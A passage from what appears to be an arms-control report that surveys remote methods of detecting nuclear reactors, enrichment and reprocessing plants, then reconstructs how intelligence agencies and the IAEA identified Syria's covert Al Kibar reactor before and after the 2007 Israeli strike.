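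It is harder to tell from satellite images whether a small reactor in a dry place is operating. Zhang and von Hippel doubted that commercial images could verify a shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor, which is in a desert and has a power of perhaps 70 megawatts. They did conclude that the similarly sized reactor at Khushab in Pakistan was operating, because an image from February 2000 showed faint vapour over some of its cooling tower's vents.

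Steam can also indicate that other kinds of plant are operating. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded that a new Chinese reprocessing plant in Gansu had probably started up, because steam had appeared periodically since January 2026 from equipment next to it. The plant's purpose was already known, and steam from an unidentified building would have been much weaker evidence.

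Satellites do not need to watch a reactor continuously. Fuel has to spend at least several weeks in a reactor before it contains a useful concentration of plutonium, so a satellite that passes every few days has several chances to observe the reactor operating, provided the sky is clear on some of those passes.

### Why centrifuges are so much harder to detect than older enrichment plants

Before centrifuges, the main enrichment method was gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly more readily. Each stage enriched the uranium so little that the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 of them. The plant typically drew 1,000 megawatts, similar to the largest AI data centres now under construction, and its three main buildings covered 36 hectares.

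The gas inside was usually hotter than 70 °C, and roof vents let out the hot air. The roofs stand out clearly in a Landsat-5 thermal image from March 1994. They are fainter in an image from February 1991, probably because of a brisk wind, but that image also shows warm plumes from the cooling towers. *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examines the archived Landsat-5 images of this plant in more detail.

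A smaller diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in China, was near the limit of what Landsat-5 could detect. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that it used 86 megawatts at full capacity. Its main building is about 600 metres long but only 60 wide, half the width of a Landsat-5 thermal pixel. A thermal image from February 1989 showed no sign of it. The plant may have been shut, or running at a temperature the sensor could not pick out. An image from February 2000, with 1-metre pixels, gave better evidence. None of the 16 cooling-tower units had a plume, although vapour was visible over a nearby coal-fired plant and the cold weather should have made any vapour from the cooling towers visible too.

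These easy cases have largely gone. The last big commercial diffusion plants, in France and the United States, closed in 2012 and 2013, and centrifuges replaced them. A diffusion plant needs an average of about 1.5 megawatts to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a year, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Based on Zhang and von Hippel's figures for electricity use, centrifuges can do it with 60 to 180 kilowatts, about what 85 to 260 H100 chips draw.

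Zhang and von Hippel calculate that the centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands gives off 150 to 460 watts of heat per square metre of building. An ordinary American office uses about 70, and the Portsmouth enrichment plant used about 2,600. A Landsat-5 image of Almelo and a sister plant in Germany, taken in July 1992, showed no convincing sign of heat. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta was smaller, and they estimated that its centrifuges would fit into 650 to 1,100 square metres, less than a tenth of one Landsat-5 pixel. Sharper thermal cameras would help detect small plants, but an operator can also start and stop centrifuges quickly, perhaps between satellite passes.

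### Tracing the power supply from a photograph

Analysts can estimate a plant's size from its electricity supply even when they cannot measure its heat. In the late 1950s the CIA worked out the power supply of several Soviet nuclear plants, starting from a magazine picture. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that his colleague Charles Reeves showed it to him in August 1958. The picture, from the popular Soviet weekly *Ogonëk*, was of the control room in Sverdlovsk for the Urals electricity network. A diagram of power stations, substations and lines covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edge of the picture cut off part of the diagram.

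The CIA was interested in three places: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a gaseous-diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose it did not know. Reeves, who had once worked in a similar control room in Boston, started with the panel for a hydroelectric station, which he recognised. A Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of how the station's lines connected. He then followed published accounts of new lines from one station to the next. In 1957, British visitors had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, and the matching panels had five and eight dots.

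Photographs from reconnaissance balloons helped by showing the strips cleared through the forest for power lines. A Soviet book gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. He recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

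In April 1959 he estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 per cent, and that the reactor at Kyshtym used 150 megawatts, give or take 30 per cent. Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and analysis of the pictures showed that his figure was about 10 per cent too high. Kyshtym was covered by cloud. He had assigned up to 100 megawatts to the closed site at Nizhnyaya Tura, but its power supply gave no indication that the Soviet Union made and stored nuclear weapons there, as was later discovered.

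Even an accurate power figure left a wide range of possible production levels. If producing 25 kilograms a year, one bomb's worth, took 1.5 megawatts, then 1,000 megawatts would be enough for about 670 bombs' worth a year. This assumes the Soviet plant was as efficient as later American ones and made only weapon-grade uranium, and neither was certain. An error in either assumption could easily have affected the production estimate more than the 10 per cent error in the power figure.

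In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt says he had expected good aerial pictures of a nuclear plant to show how much electricity and cooling water it used. But interpreting the pictures took months, because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants and American ones were a limited guide.

The method worked because a diffusion plant used so much electricity that the network had to be built around it. The same is true of a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts, which is why researchers use grid records to look for AI computing. By contrast, a centrifuge plant using only a few hundred kilowatts could share a line with a town.

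### Krypton-85 and the search for reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant may have no distinctive heat or shape, but it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. The gas forms when uranium nuclei split, and most of it stays inside the fuel until a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the rods. Krypton is a noble gas, so it barely reacts with anything, and neither ordinary filters nor rain remove it. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, writes that equipment to capture it exists but that no plant is believed to use it routinely.

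The United States and Britain relied on krypton-85 early in the Cold War. British Canberra bombers flew high over the Soviet Union, pumping air into bottles for laboratories to analyse. At the time, the atmosphere contained little of the gas from other sources. In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated the Soviet plutonium stockpile from the total krypton-85 in the northern atmosphere, after correcting for decay and subtracting the American share.

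Decades of reprocessing have since raised the background, which in 2010 was about 1.36 becquerels (decays a second) per cubic metre of northern air. Schoeppner assumes that separating 8 kilograms of plutonium releases 128 trillion becquerels. If a plant released this evenly over a year and the gas mixed through the lowest kilometre of air, one day's output could double the background over only about 260 square kilometres. Laboratories measure the concentration to within about 3 per cent, so they might notice a rise of 6 per cent. A day's output could produce that rise over some 4,300 square kilometres, around 2 per cent of Syria.

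Distance therefore matters a great deal. Schoeppner lists the smallest rates of plutonium separation that measurements could reliably detect near two known plants:

| Distance from plant | Smallest detectable rate | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | About 80 years | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | About 4 years | Karlsruhe |
| 40 km | 200 g a week | About 9 months | Karlsruhe |
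| 60 km | 6,300 g a week | About 9 days | Tokai, Japan |
| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | About 8 weeks | Karlsruhe |

The figure for Tokai is worse than the one for Karlsruhe, even though the latter is for twice the distance, because local winds carried less of the gas towards the detector. If Yongbyon separated 8 kilograms every two months, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would pick up the gas on roughly 15 per cent of the days when the plant released it. Because of the winds, detectors abroad would be unlikely to pick it up at all. In the 1990s Russia let the CIA supply monitoring equipment for its embassy in Pyongyang, and Schoeppner says that it was probably meant to measure krypton-85.

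Finding a plant at an unknown location is harder than watching a known one. A dense enough network of fixed stations would cost too much, so Schoeppner considers taking air samples at random locations. About 50 samples a day would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting significant reprocessing in an area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China. For a plant that separates only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, 50 samples a day would give about a 50 per cent chance, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 150.

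False alarms are a problem here too. In *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, Schoeppner estimates that monitoring the region would require 50 to 100 samples a day, and counts a sample as suspicious if it is more than two standard deviations above the background. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of samples containing only background levels will exceed that limit, or one or two false alarms a day. Investigators could check each one against wind records and further samples, but they would have to do this every day for years.

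The number of samples would fall to about 10 a day if France and Britain stopped reprocessing and the background then declined. Britain stopped in 2022, but France continues, and the Chinese plant that Kobayashi describes would add a new source.

### Uranium particles in the air

Detecting enrichment by its emissions is even harder. Leaked uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form tiny particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound that, according to MIT News' *Explained*, comes only from uranium processing. But a centrifuge plant leaks very little, and the particles soon become too sparse to detect. Kemp, in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking instead for the conversion plant, which makes the hexafluoride that centrifuges need. Göttsche and Glaser's book cites estimates that conversion plants emit 100 to 1,000 times as much as centrifuge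 plants. In a state with a declared conversion plant, the particles could come from that plant, so the method is most useful where there should be no conversion at all.

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reviewed the field and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how much a secret plant would emit. He thought more research could improve the prospects, but that long-term verification would have to depend on other methods. The Additional Protocol allows the IAEA to collect samples over wide areas once its board approves the procedure, but as of 2021 the agency was not doing so.

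### Antineutrinos

A running reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that no wall can stop. The fragments of split nuclei give them off as they decay, and almost all of them can pass through the whole Earth without hitting anything. They carry away about 5 per cent of the energy from fission, and nearly all the rest turns into heat or electricity at the plant.

Antineutrinos are hard to detect because they rarely interact with matter. A detector uses a large mass of hydrogen-rich material, such as water or plastic. Occasionally an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus, turning its proton into a neutron and ejecting a positron. The positron immediately produces a flash of light, and a second signal follows a fraction of a millisecond later, when another nucleus captures the neutron. This pair of signals helps physicists distinguish antineutrinos from other radiation. Physicists are still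 refining the detector materials. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (2025) describes a plastic containing lithium-6, which captures neutrons and produces a recognisable pulse.

The number of events a detector records rises in proportion to the reactor's power and the detector's mass, and falls with the square of the distance. If a one-tonne detector 25 metres from a 3,000-megawatt power reactor records 1,000 events a day, it would take a detector of about 16,000 tonnes to record one event a day from a 30-megawatt reactor 10 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres, it would take 1.6 million tonnes. Göttsche and Glaser's book therefore rules out finding an unknown 30-megawatt reactor from hundreds of kilometres away for the foreseeable future.

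Other reactors add to the background of antineutrinos, as they do with krypton. The *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024) describes a study of how large water detectors would perform in regions with many, some or few big reactors. It also notes that power reactors are easy to find by other means, so the useful targets are small reactors of around 50 megawatts, which emit the fewest antineutrinos.

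The technique is more promising beside a known reactor. Plutonium-239 produces fewer detectable antineutrinos per fission than uranium-235, so the count changes as plutonium builds up in the fuel. Alekseev, Belov and colleagues (2024) explore using this change to track both a reactor's power and its plutonium without opening it, in *Long term remote reactor power and fuel composition monitoring using antineutrinos*. That would help with estimating production, one of the hardest tasks in remote monitoring. But the detector has to be installed close to the reactor, which normally requires the owner's agreement.

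### Environmental sampling

A plant gives off little heat until it runs, and a reactor produces no krypton-85 or antineutrinos to detect until it runs. Environmental sampling can work even at a plant that never started, if someone handled nuclear material there.

Inspectors usually wipe surfaces with clean cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to specialised laboratories. Technicians there find individual uranium particles and measure the proportion of each isotope with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, some 90 million of these would be uranium-235, which is enough to distinguish natural uranium from power-station fuel, or either from bomb material. If an operator declares that a plant has never enriched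 uranium above 4.5 per cent and inspectors find one particle at 60 per cent, the operator has to explain it.

Environmental sampling entered routine IAEA use in the 1990s, after samples from Iraq helped expose that country's secret weapons programme. Piksaikin, Pshakin and Roshchenko (2006), in *Review of Methods and Instruments for Determining Undeclared Nuclear Materials and Activities*, call it a powerful means of detecting undeclared work. It is cheaper than most alternatives, and it is difficult to clean a building thoroughly enough to defeat it.

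A particle shows that a certain kind of material was present at some time, but not how much. It may also have arrived on equipment or clothing from somewhere else, so inspectors take many samples and ask the state to account for what they find.

Access is necessary because most of the evidence stays indoors or close by. Filters catch most particles before they leave a plant, and the wind disperses the rest. PNNL, a US government laboratory, studied releases from the former plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and found that in some common weather conditions the plume probably reached the ground within several kilometres of the stack. A 1999 IAEA study concluded that soil samples from farther away would usually contain too little material to detect.

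Rivers are sometimes an exception, because they carry a plant's waste off the site. Schoeppner reports that water from the Rhône contained 20 to 50 becquerels of tritium per litre beside Marcoule, a French nuclear site, and 1 to 10 downstream. Ordinary water contains less than 1. Sampling river water works for a large plant that discharges into the river, if the sampler can reach the bank. For a small or idle plant, inspectors normally have to enter the site, as they did at Al Kibar before finding uranium there.

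## Al Kibar before the strike

Syria spent about six years building the reactor, and satellites passed over it throughout. The main source for American intelligence's assessment of the site is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session on 24 April 2008 in which unnamed officials showed reporters a video and answered questions. The officials were trying to persuade the reporters and would not discuss their sources. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, later described the episode in his memoirs. Israel acknowledged the bombing only in March 2018, and Amos Yadlin, its military intelligence chief in 2007, spoke about the operation again in August 2026. These accounts agree on the main events but not on every date.

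### What satellites photographed

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2008) uses satellite images to date the start of construction to between 26 April and 4 August 2001. These are presumably the dates of the last image without building work and the first image with it. Archived images later allowed analysts to date the start to within 100 days.

A commercial satellite photographed the site again in mid-September 2003, on the 16th according to JTA (2007) or the 13th according to Fox News. GeoEye, which owned the image, released it in October 2007, and Taipei Times (2007) reported that it showed construction of the main building already well under way. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) examines a 2004 image that shows no security fence around the building but does show the trace of a pipeline leading to it from a water-treatment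 plant in the desert.

American spy satellites had also photographed the building, but the only high-quality images analysts later found in their archive were taken after the exterior was complete, when the inside was no longer visible. The type of reactor may help explain this, because it allows the roof to go on early. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, note that North Korean engineers build a reactor vessel gradually on site, so they do not need to leave the building open for a crane to lower in large parts.

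The river end of the site changed last. An image from 10 August 2007 shows a square building, about 47 metres on each side and about 780 metres from the Euphrates, and what looks like a pump station on the bank. An earlier, undated image on Google Earth shows the building without the pump station. Albright and Brannan thought it would have been very difficult to tell what the site was for from the earlier image.

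### What the Americans and Israelis suspected

US agencies were suspicious of Syria's contacts with North Korea several years before they linked them to a particular site. In 2001 they obtained information about contacts between senior Syrians and North Korean nuclear officials, which helped them understand older reports. They concluded that the cooperation had probably begun as early as 1997. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction started, and in 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site there. By 2003 analysts judged that the contacts were probably nuclear because of who was taking part, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

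In 2005 US intelligence agencies received indications of a joint Syrian and North Korean project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the river. The officials at the briefing dated this discovery loosely to 2005 or 2006, but former CIA director Michael Hayden puts it earlier. According to Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director*, an interview about his memoirs, his notes record that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, found the site in 2004 and marked it "enigmatic". Another unnamed official said in October 2007 that analysts had studied the building closely almost from the beginning but could not tell whether it was a nuclear threat, according to the Taipei Times. These accounts would be consistent if image analysts logged the building in 2004 and their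 colleagues connected it with North Korea a year or two later.

Hayden says that in 2004 the National Security Agency intercepted transmissions from the area to North Korea, in a code that the CIA could not break. Relying on German press reports, *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) describes an unusual number of telephone calls between Al Kibar and Pyongyang, and says that the Americans passed their file to Israel.

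Israel knew less. In December 2003 its intelligence chiefs were surprised to learn that Libya had a secret nuclear programme. Oleson, citing a *Haaretz* account published after the 2018 disclosure, writes that analysts at Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported in February 2004 that Syria had one too. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, was sceptical. In mid-2006 military intelligence asked Mossad to help settle the question. Yadlin estimated Israel's knowledge of the matter in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026).

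One reason for this ignorance was how secretly Syria ran the project. President Bashar al-Assad had entrusted it to General Mohammed Suleiman, who worked through a small organisation outside the regular armed forces. Even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor. Suleiman's men sent important messages on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers, so analysts, who often rely on intercepted conversations to explain a puzzling building, had few to intercept.

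### Which signs of a reactor were missing

The officials said three features would have identified the building as a reactor: a massive electricity supply, massive ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system. None was visible from outside. Hayden said the building looked from the air like a Walmart, a large, plain American supermarket.

After US officials briefed them, David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security published a longer study of the concealment in May 2008. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) reproduces a summary. The building looked small and shallow, but much of its contents was probably in underground chambers tens of metres deep. Syria had apparently buried the electric cables. The site used river water for cooling instead of cooling towers, and the air louvres along the walls were not visible from above.

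Syria also disguised the building's shape by adding thin walls and a light roof around the finished tall reactor hall, so that it looked like a plain box from above. The building stood in a canyon with an earth mound across the bottom. Both blocked the view from the ground, but not from a satellite.

Al Kibar would have lacked some features of a typical nuclear power station even if Syria had hidden nothing. A reactor that generates no electricity needs no outgoing power lines, and one beside a large river can manage without a cooling tower. The site also had no fence, and Oleson reports that no guards or air defences were visible. This was misleading because analysts tend to expect such protection at a valuable secret site.

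The missing stack misled James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear arms control. A gas-cooled reactor normally vents slightly radioactive carbon dioxide through a tall stack. In *Syria's Short Stack*, Acton (2008) admits he had been telling people that if the building was a reactor, it could not be close to completion. US experts believed a pipe or small stack could have gone up through the false roof after the reactor started.

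Albright and Brannan had been misled in a similar way in October 2007, although they correctly suspected a reactor. They noticed a faint square on the flat roof, about 24 metres by 22, and suggested that Syria might later build an upper storey there. They concluded that the building was too incomplete to compare definitively with Yongbyon. According to the officials, the reactor hall was already finished underneath.

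### The ground photographs

In the spring of 2007, dozens of photographs taken at the site, some inside the building, settled what it was. Accounts differ on how Israel got them. The most detailed is *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Makovsky writes that in the first days of March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board, and Mossad agents broke into his home there while he was out. In less than an hour they copied material from his computer, including about three dozen colour photographs.

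The German magazine *Der Spiegel* placed the theft in London. A 2012 book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal also describes agents breaking into a laptop at a London hotel, but dates the break-in to July 2007. *The Attack on Syria’s al-Kibar Nuclear Facility* (Gartenstein-Ross and Goodman, 2009) cites an ABC News report that Israel either planted a mole at the site or persuaded a worker to help that summer. Both dates are too late to explain the photographs that Dagan took to Washington that spring, though Israel may have run more than one operation. Yadlin, who was in a position to know, said only that there had been "an operation with a Syrian scientist".

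Dagan showed the pictures to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. In April he took copies to Hayden and to the White House, although Abrams, then a White House official, remembers the visit as being in May (*Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, 2013). Dagan never told Hayden where the pictures came from. The CIA guessed that somebody had downloaded them from a careless scientist's computer. The United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, so President George W. Bush ordered his agencies to verify the evidence.

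The CIA first had to rule out forgery. Its experts suspected that somebody had altered the writing on a truck in one of the photographs, but they found no sign of forgery in the others. Analysts also had to show that the photographs were of the building at Al Kibar, so they compared the positions of windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite images. In one case they traced a duct from a crawlspace inside the building out through a window, then found the same window and duct in an overhead image. They also built a three-dimensional computer model from the photographs, and it matched the satellite images.

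The photographs were taken at different stages of construction, some before Syria had added the outer walls. They showed a steel liner and the reinforced-concrete vessel it fitted into. A network of small water pipes on the outside of the liner would have protected the concrete from the reactor's heat. Rows of vertical tubes for control rods and refuelling ran through the top of the vessel. In this type of reactor, carbon dioxide flows through the core and carries the heat to heat exchangers, where water takes it away. The officials identified sealed concrete rooms for the heat exchangers and a pool for used fuel.

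Analysts then tried to explain the building in other ways. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel storage and turbines, and the site had neither. An irrigation or water-treatment plant would have needed pipes to carry the water onwards, and the analysts saw none. They also considered whether North Korea had built the reactor in Syria for its own use, to replace the one it had promised to shut down, but thought this less likely. The CIA then gave the evidence to a "red team" of analysts new to the case and told them to argue that the building was something other than a reactor. According to a former official quoted by Makovsky, the team answered that if it was not a nuclear reactor, it was a fake one.

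In June 2007, according to Makovsky, Israeli special forces went within a mile of the site to take more pictures and collect soil. Oleson, again citing *Der Spiegel*, says they were discovered and returned without convincing evidence.

### How closely it resembled Yongbyon

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon was the obvious comparison, because the officials said no other country had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years. Outside researchers made their own comparisons using satellite images and the photographs released in April 2008.

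| Feature | Yongbyon | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Gas-cooled, with graphite | Gas-cooled, with graphite |
| Heat output | 20 to 25 megawatts | About 25 megawatts, according to the allegation |
| Electricity | About 5 megawatts | None |
| Length of outer walls | About the same as at Al Kibar | About 47 metres |
| Top of the building | Raised roof, about 32 by 24 metres | Flat false roof with a faint square, about 24 by 22 metres |
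| Fuel channels | 97 | 52 or 56 |
| Cooling | Tower | River water, through an underground tank |
| Stack | Tall and thin | None visible |
| Reprocessing plant | Beside the reactor | None found nearby |

Satellite images alone were a poor way to compare the Al Kibar building with the Yongbyon reactor, because the similarities were mostly inside and the differences mostly outside. Before Syria added thin walls and a false roof, the building's profile also resembled Yongbyon's.

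The number of fuel channels led to a dispute about the reactor's size. Early press reports called the pattern of holes "virtually identical" to Yongbyon's. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis counted the holes in the photograph and found only about 60 per cent as many as at Yongbyon. He gave the total as 56, although the rows he listed add up to 52. He estimated that the core had about a fifth of the volume of Yongbyon's and would have produced about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, compared with 5 to 7 at Yongbyon.

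That estimate is probably too low. Lewis cubed the 60 per cent, but the number of channels depends on the area of the core as seen from above, not on its width. The longest rows had 8 channels at Al Kibar and 11 at Yongbyon. With equal spacing and the same proportions, the ratio of the volumes is

(8 ÷ 11)³ ≈ 0.38.

This would mean roughly 2 to 3 kilograms of plutonium a year if each cubic metre of the core produced as much as at Yongbyon. Lewis noted that the channels or fuel rods might have been a different size, in which case their number would be a poor guide to output. Hayden rejected the idea of a smaller reactor. Lewis's *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate* reports that Hayden told journalists the reactor was of "similar size and technology" and would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

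### How confident the American officials were

US intelligence gave President Bush four conclusions. It had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. It had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and that confidence rose after the strike because of what the agencies then observed. It had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

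One official insisted that these levels showed how much of each conclusion rested on direct evidence and how much on reasoning, not how sure the agencies were. The official said the agencies believed all four conclusions.

The officials' evidence for the reactor was the photographs and a building that matched them. Their evidence of North Korean help at the site was less direct. They showed an undated picture of Othman beside Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon. A Syrian number plate in the picture showed only that it was taken in Syria. They also had reports of a cargo that went from North Korea to Syria in 2006, "probably" to Al Kibar. Makovsky writes that Mossad's photographs showed North Korean workers at the site. But when reporters asked for pictures of North Koreans there, the officials said they had none more compelling than the one of Chon.

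The resemblance to Yongbyon was weaker evidence of North Korean involvement than it first appeared. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that the Yongbyon reactor is based on Calder Hall, a 1950s British design that had been available for decades. Lewis made a similar argument in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008). He accepted that North Koreans were involved but wondered how much Syria could have done without them.

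The officials concluded that the reactor was for weapons mostly by ruling out other purposes. It could not supply electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had, so they saw no use for it except making plutonium. They thought Syria would have accepted the expense and the political risk only for a weapons programme. However, they had found no reprocessing plant and no sign of work on a warhead. When a reporter said that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, an official agreed. Another reporter asked where the uranium fuel would come from, and the officials had nothing they could share.

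These gaps could have meant that the rest of the programme did not exist, or that nobody had found it. Nineteen years later, according to Al Majalla, the IAEA reported that Syria had also had a fuel-making plant and that the programme had included plans for reprocessing. So at least some of the missing parts existed in 2007, but American intelligence had not found them.

On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) told the public there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. It did not mention low confidence, a phrase that had mattered a great deal the previous summer, when Bush was deciding whether to order a US strike on the site.

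### Did satellites miss Al Kibar?

A commercial satellite photographed the building at Al Kibar four years before the strike, and American analysts had a record of it by 2006 at the latest. Satellites therefore did not miss the site itself, although people often describe Al Kibar as a reactor that they missed. Israeli intelligence did overlook it for years, and a former intelligence chief told Ynetnews that the failure was comparable to the surprise attack of October 1973.

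After the bombing drew attention to the area, people without access to secret images found the building within weeks. Albright and Brannan identified it in October 2007, after an extensive search of commercial images of the Euphrates valley. Their report named a nearby town, and the blogger at Ogle Earth (2007) only had to look 7 miles north of it on Google Earth to find what he called an "unmistakable candidate". But he already knew there was a reactor to look for. Before the raid, the building had been one of many large, plain buildings in Syria.

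The claim is much closer to the truth as applied to the building's purpose, though Hayden disputed even that. In a 2008 speech, he said the CIA would soon have identified the reactor without the photographs, because Syria laid pipes to the river for a massive cooling system in the spring of 2007. This can't be tested, since Israel already had the photographs by then. Lewis was suspicious of the account because it made the CIA look so good.

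The pipes would have strengthened the case for a reactor, but water-treatment plants and power stations have pipes and pumps too. The SIPRI paper traces a pipeline between the building and the desert water-treatment plant, which could suggest that the water had a different use. The IAEA examined the pumps on the ground in 2008 and still did not rule out a non-nuclear purpose. The agency did not confirm until September 2026 that the cooling system, by then uncovered, was consistent with a reactor (Al-Monitor, 2026).

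Satellite images helped show how close the reactor was to being ready to operate. Syria finished the outside of the pump house and pipeline in early August 2007. The officials said that no construction visible to satellites remained after that, and that they had to assume Syria might start the reactor at any time, although they thought weeks or months of testing were likely. Yadlin said that Israel believed it had about two months. Until the reactor began to give off heat, further satellite images might have looked the same whether the start was a week or a year away. Israel bombed the reactor about a month after the last visible work, between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m. on 6 September. The officials said the reactor had not yet received any fuel.

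Because the reactor had no fuel, it had made no plutonium, and analysts could only estimate how much it would have made. It would have made about 6.4 kilograms a year if it ran all year at 25 megawatts and produced about 0.7 grams per megawatt-day, close to the CIA's figure of about 6 kilograms for Yongbyon. But that estimate depends on the 25-megawatt figure. The fuel channels that raised doubts about the reactor's size were visible only in the ground photographs.

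## Al Kibar after the strike, 2007 to 2026

The bombing exposed the inside of the building to satellites for the first time since Syria had roofed it. Two governments later gave the IAEA images taken shortly after the strike. The agency's analysts could make out a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a pool for used fuel. A reactor of the suspected type would need all of these. The agency also bought a radar image from the same period, which was consistent with the other images as far as its resolution allowed.

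Within seven weeks of the strike, Syrian workers had covered parts of the ruin, removed equipment, and demolished and buried the rest, leaving nothing visible. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they filled the reactor cavity with sand from a nearby hill and put up a large metal building on top. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thinks it "very possible" that Syria also set off explosions to hinder an investigation.

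The IAEA could not follow any of this as it happened. The first commercial image it could obtain dates from 24 October 2007, when Syria had already cleared and levelled much of the site. No government told the agency about a reactor until April 2008. Al-Bab (2026) points out that if the building had been innocent, Syria could easily have allayed suspicion by inviting journalists to the ruins. But a government that had lost a secret missile plant might also have cleared the site and kept journalists away, so the clean-up was only weak evidence of a reactor.

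### One day at the site

On 2 May 2008 the IAEA asked to visit Al Kibar and three other places that some governments had linked to it. Syria agreed only to a visit to Al Kibar. Inspectors spent 23 June there and could enter every building on the site, but the building they had come to investigate no longer existed.

Syrian officials told the IAEA inspectors that the building had been a military one connected with missiles. They said it could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and large quantities of treated water, and Syria lacked enough trained people. The inspectors saw river pumps working, with enough power to run them. The IAEA calculated that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor.

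The samples were a bigger problem for Syria because laboratories found particles of chemically processed natural uranium in them. Syria replied that the uranium must have come from Israel's missiles. It also pointed out that one sample contained three particles, while four others taken within 30 metres contained none.

Weapons-makers who use uranium for its density normally choose depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In February 2009 the IAEA reported that the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were inconsistent with munitions. By then laboratories had found more particles, of a type not in Syria's declared stocks. Israel said only that it "could not have been the source" of the uranium.

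The particles showed that processed uranium had reached the site, but not how. A reactor that had never been fueled could not have produced them. They might have arrived on equipment or clothing from a fuel plant. The discovery of such a plant in 2026 makes this explanation likely, but the IAEA could not test it in 2008.

In its first full report, in November 2008, the IAEA said the building and its water supply resembled those of a reactor, but the agency could not exclude a non-nuclear use. According to Dawn, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, said the report did not show that the building was a reactor and that Syria would allow no more visits. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at the three other sites soon after the IAEA had asked to visit them.

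### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

Inspectors did not return to Al Kibar before the IAEA reached its firmer conclusion in May 2011. The agency became more confident mainly because Syria's explanations failed when it checked them.

The water supply was the clearest evidence against Syria's account. Syria said that the pumps had served a civilian water-treatment plant about 5 kilometres to the east. Images from before the strike showed pipes carrying river water to the building and another returning it to the river downstream of the pump house. A reactor cooled with river water would use this layout. The pumps were not connected to the treatment plant until after the bombing, when Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the plant. A building for missiles would not have needed so much water.

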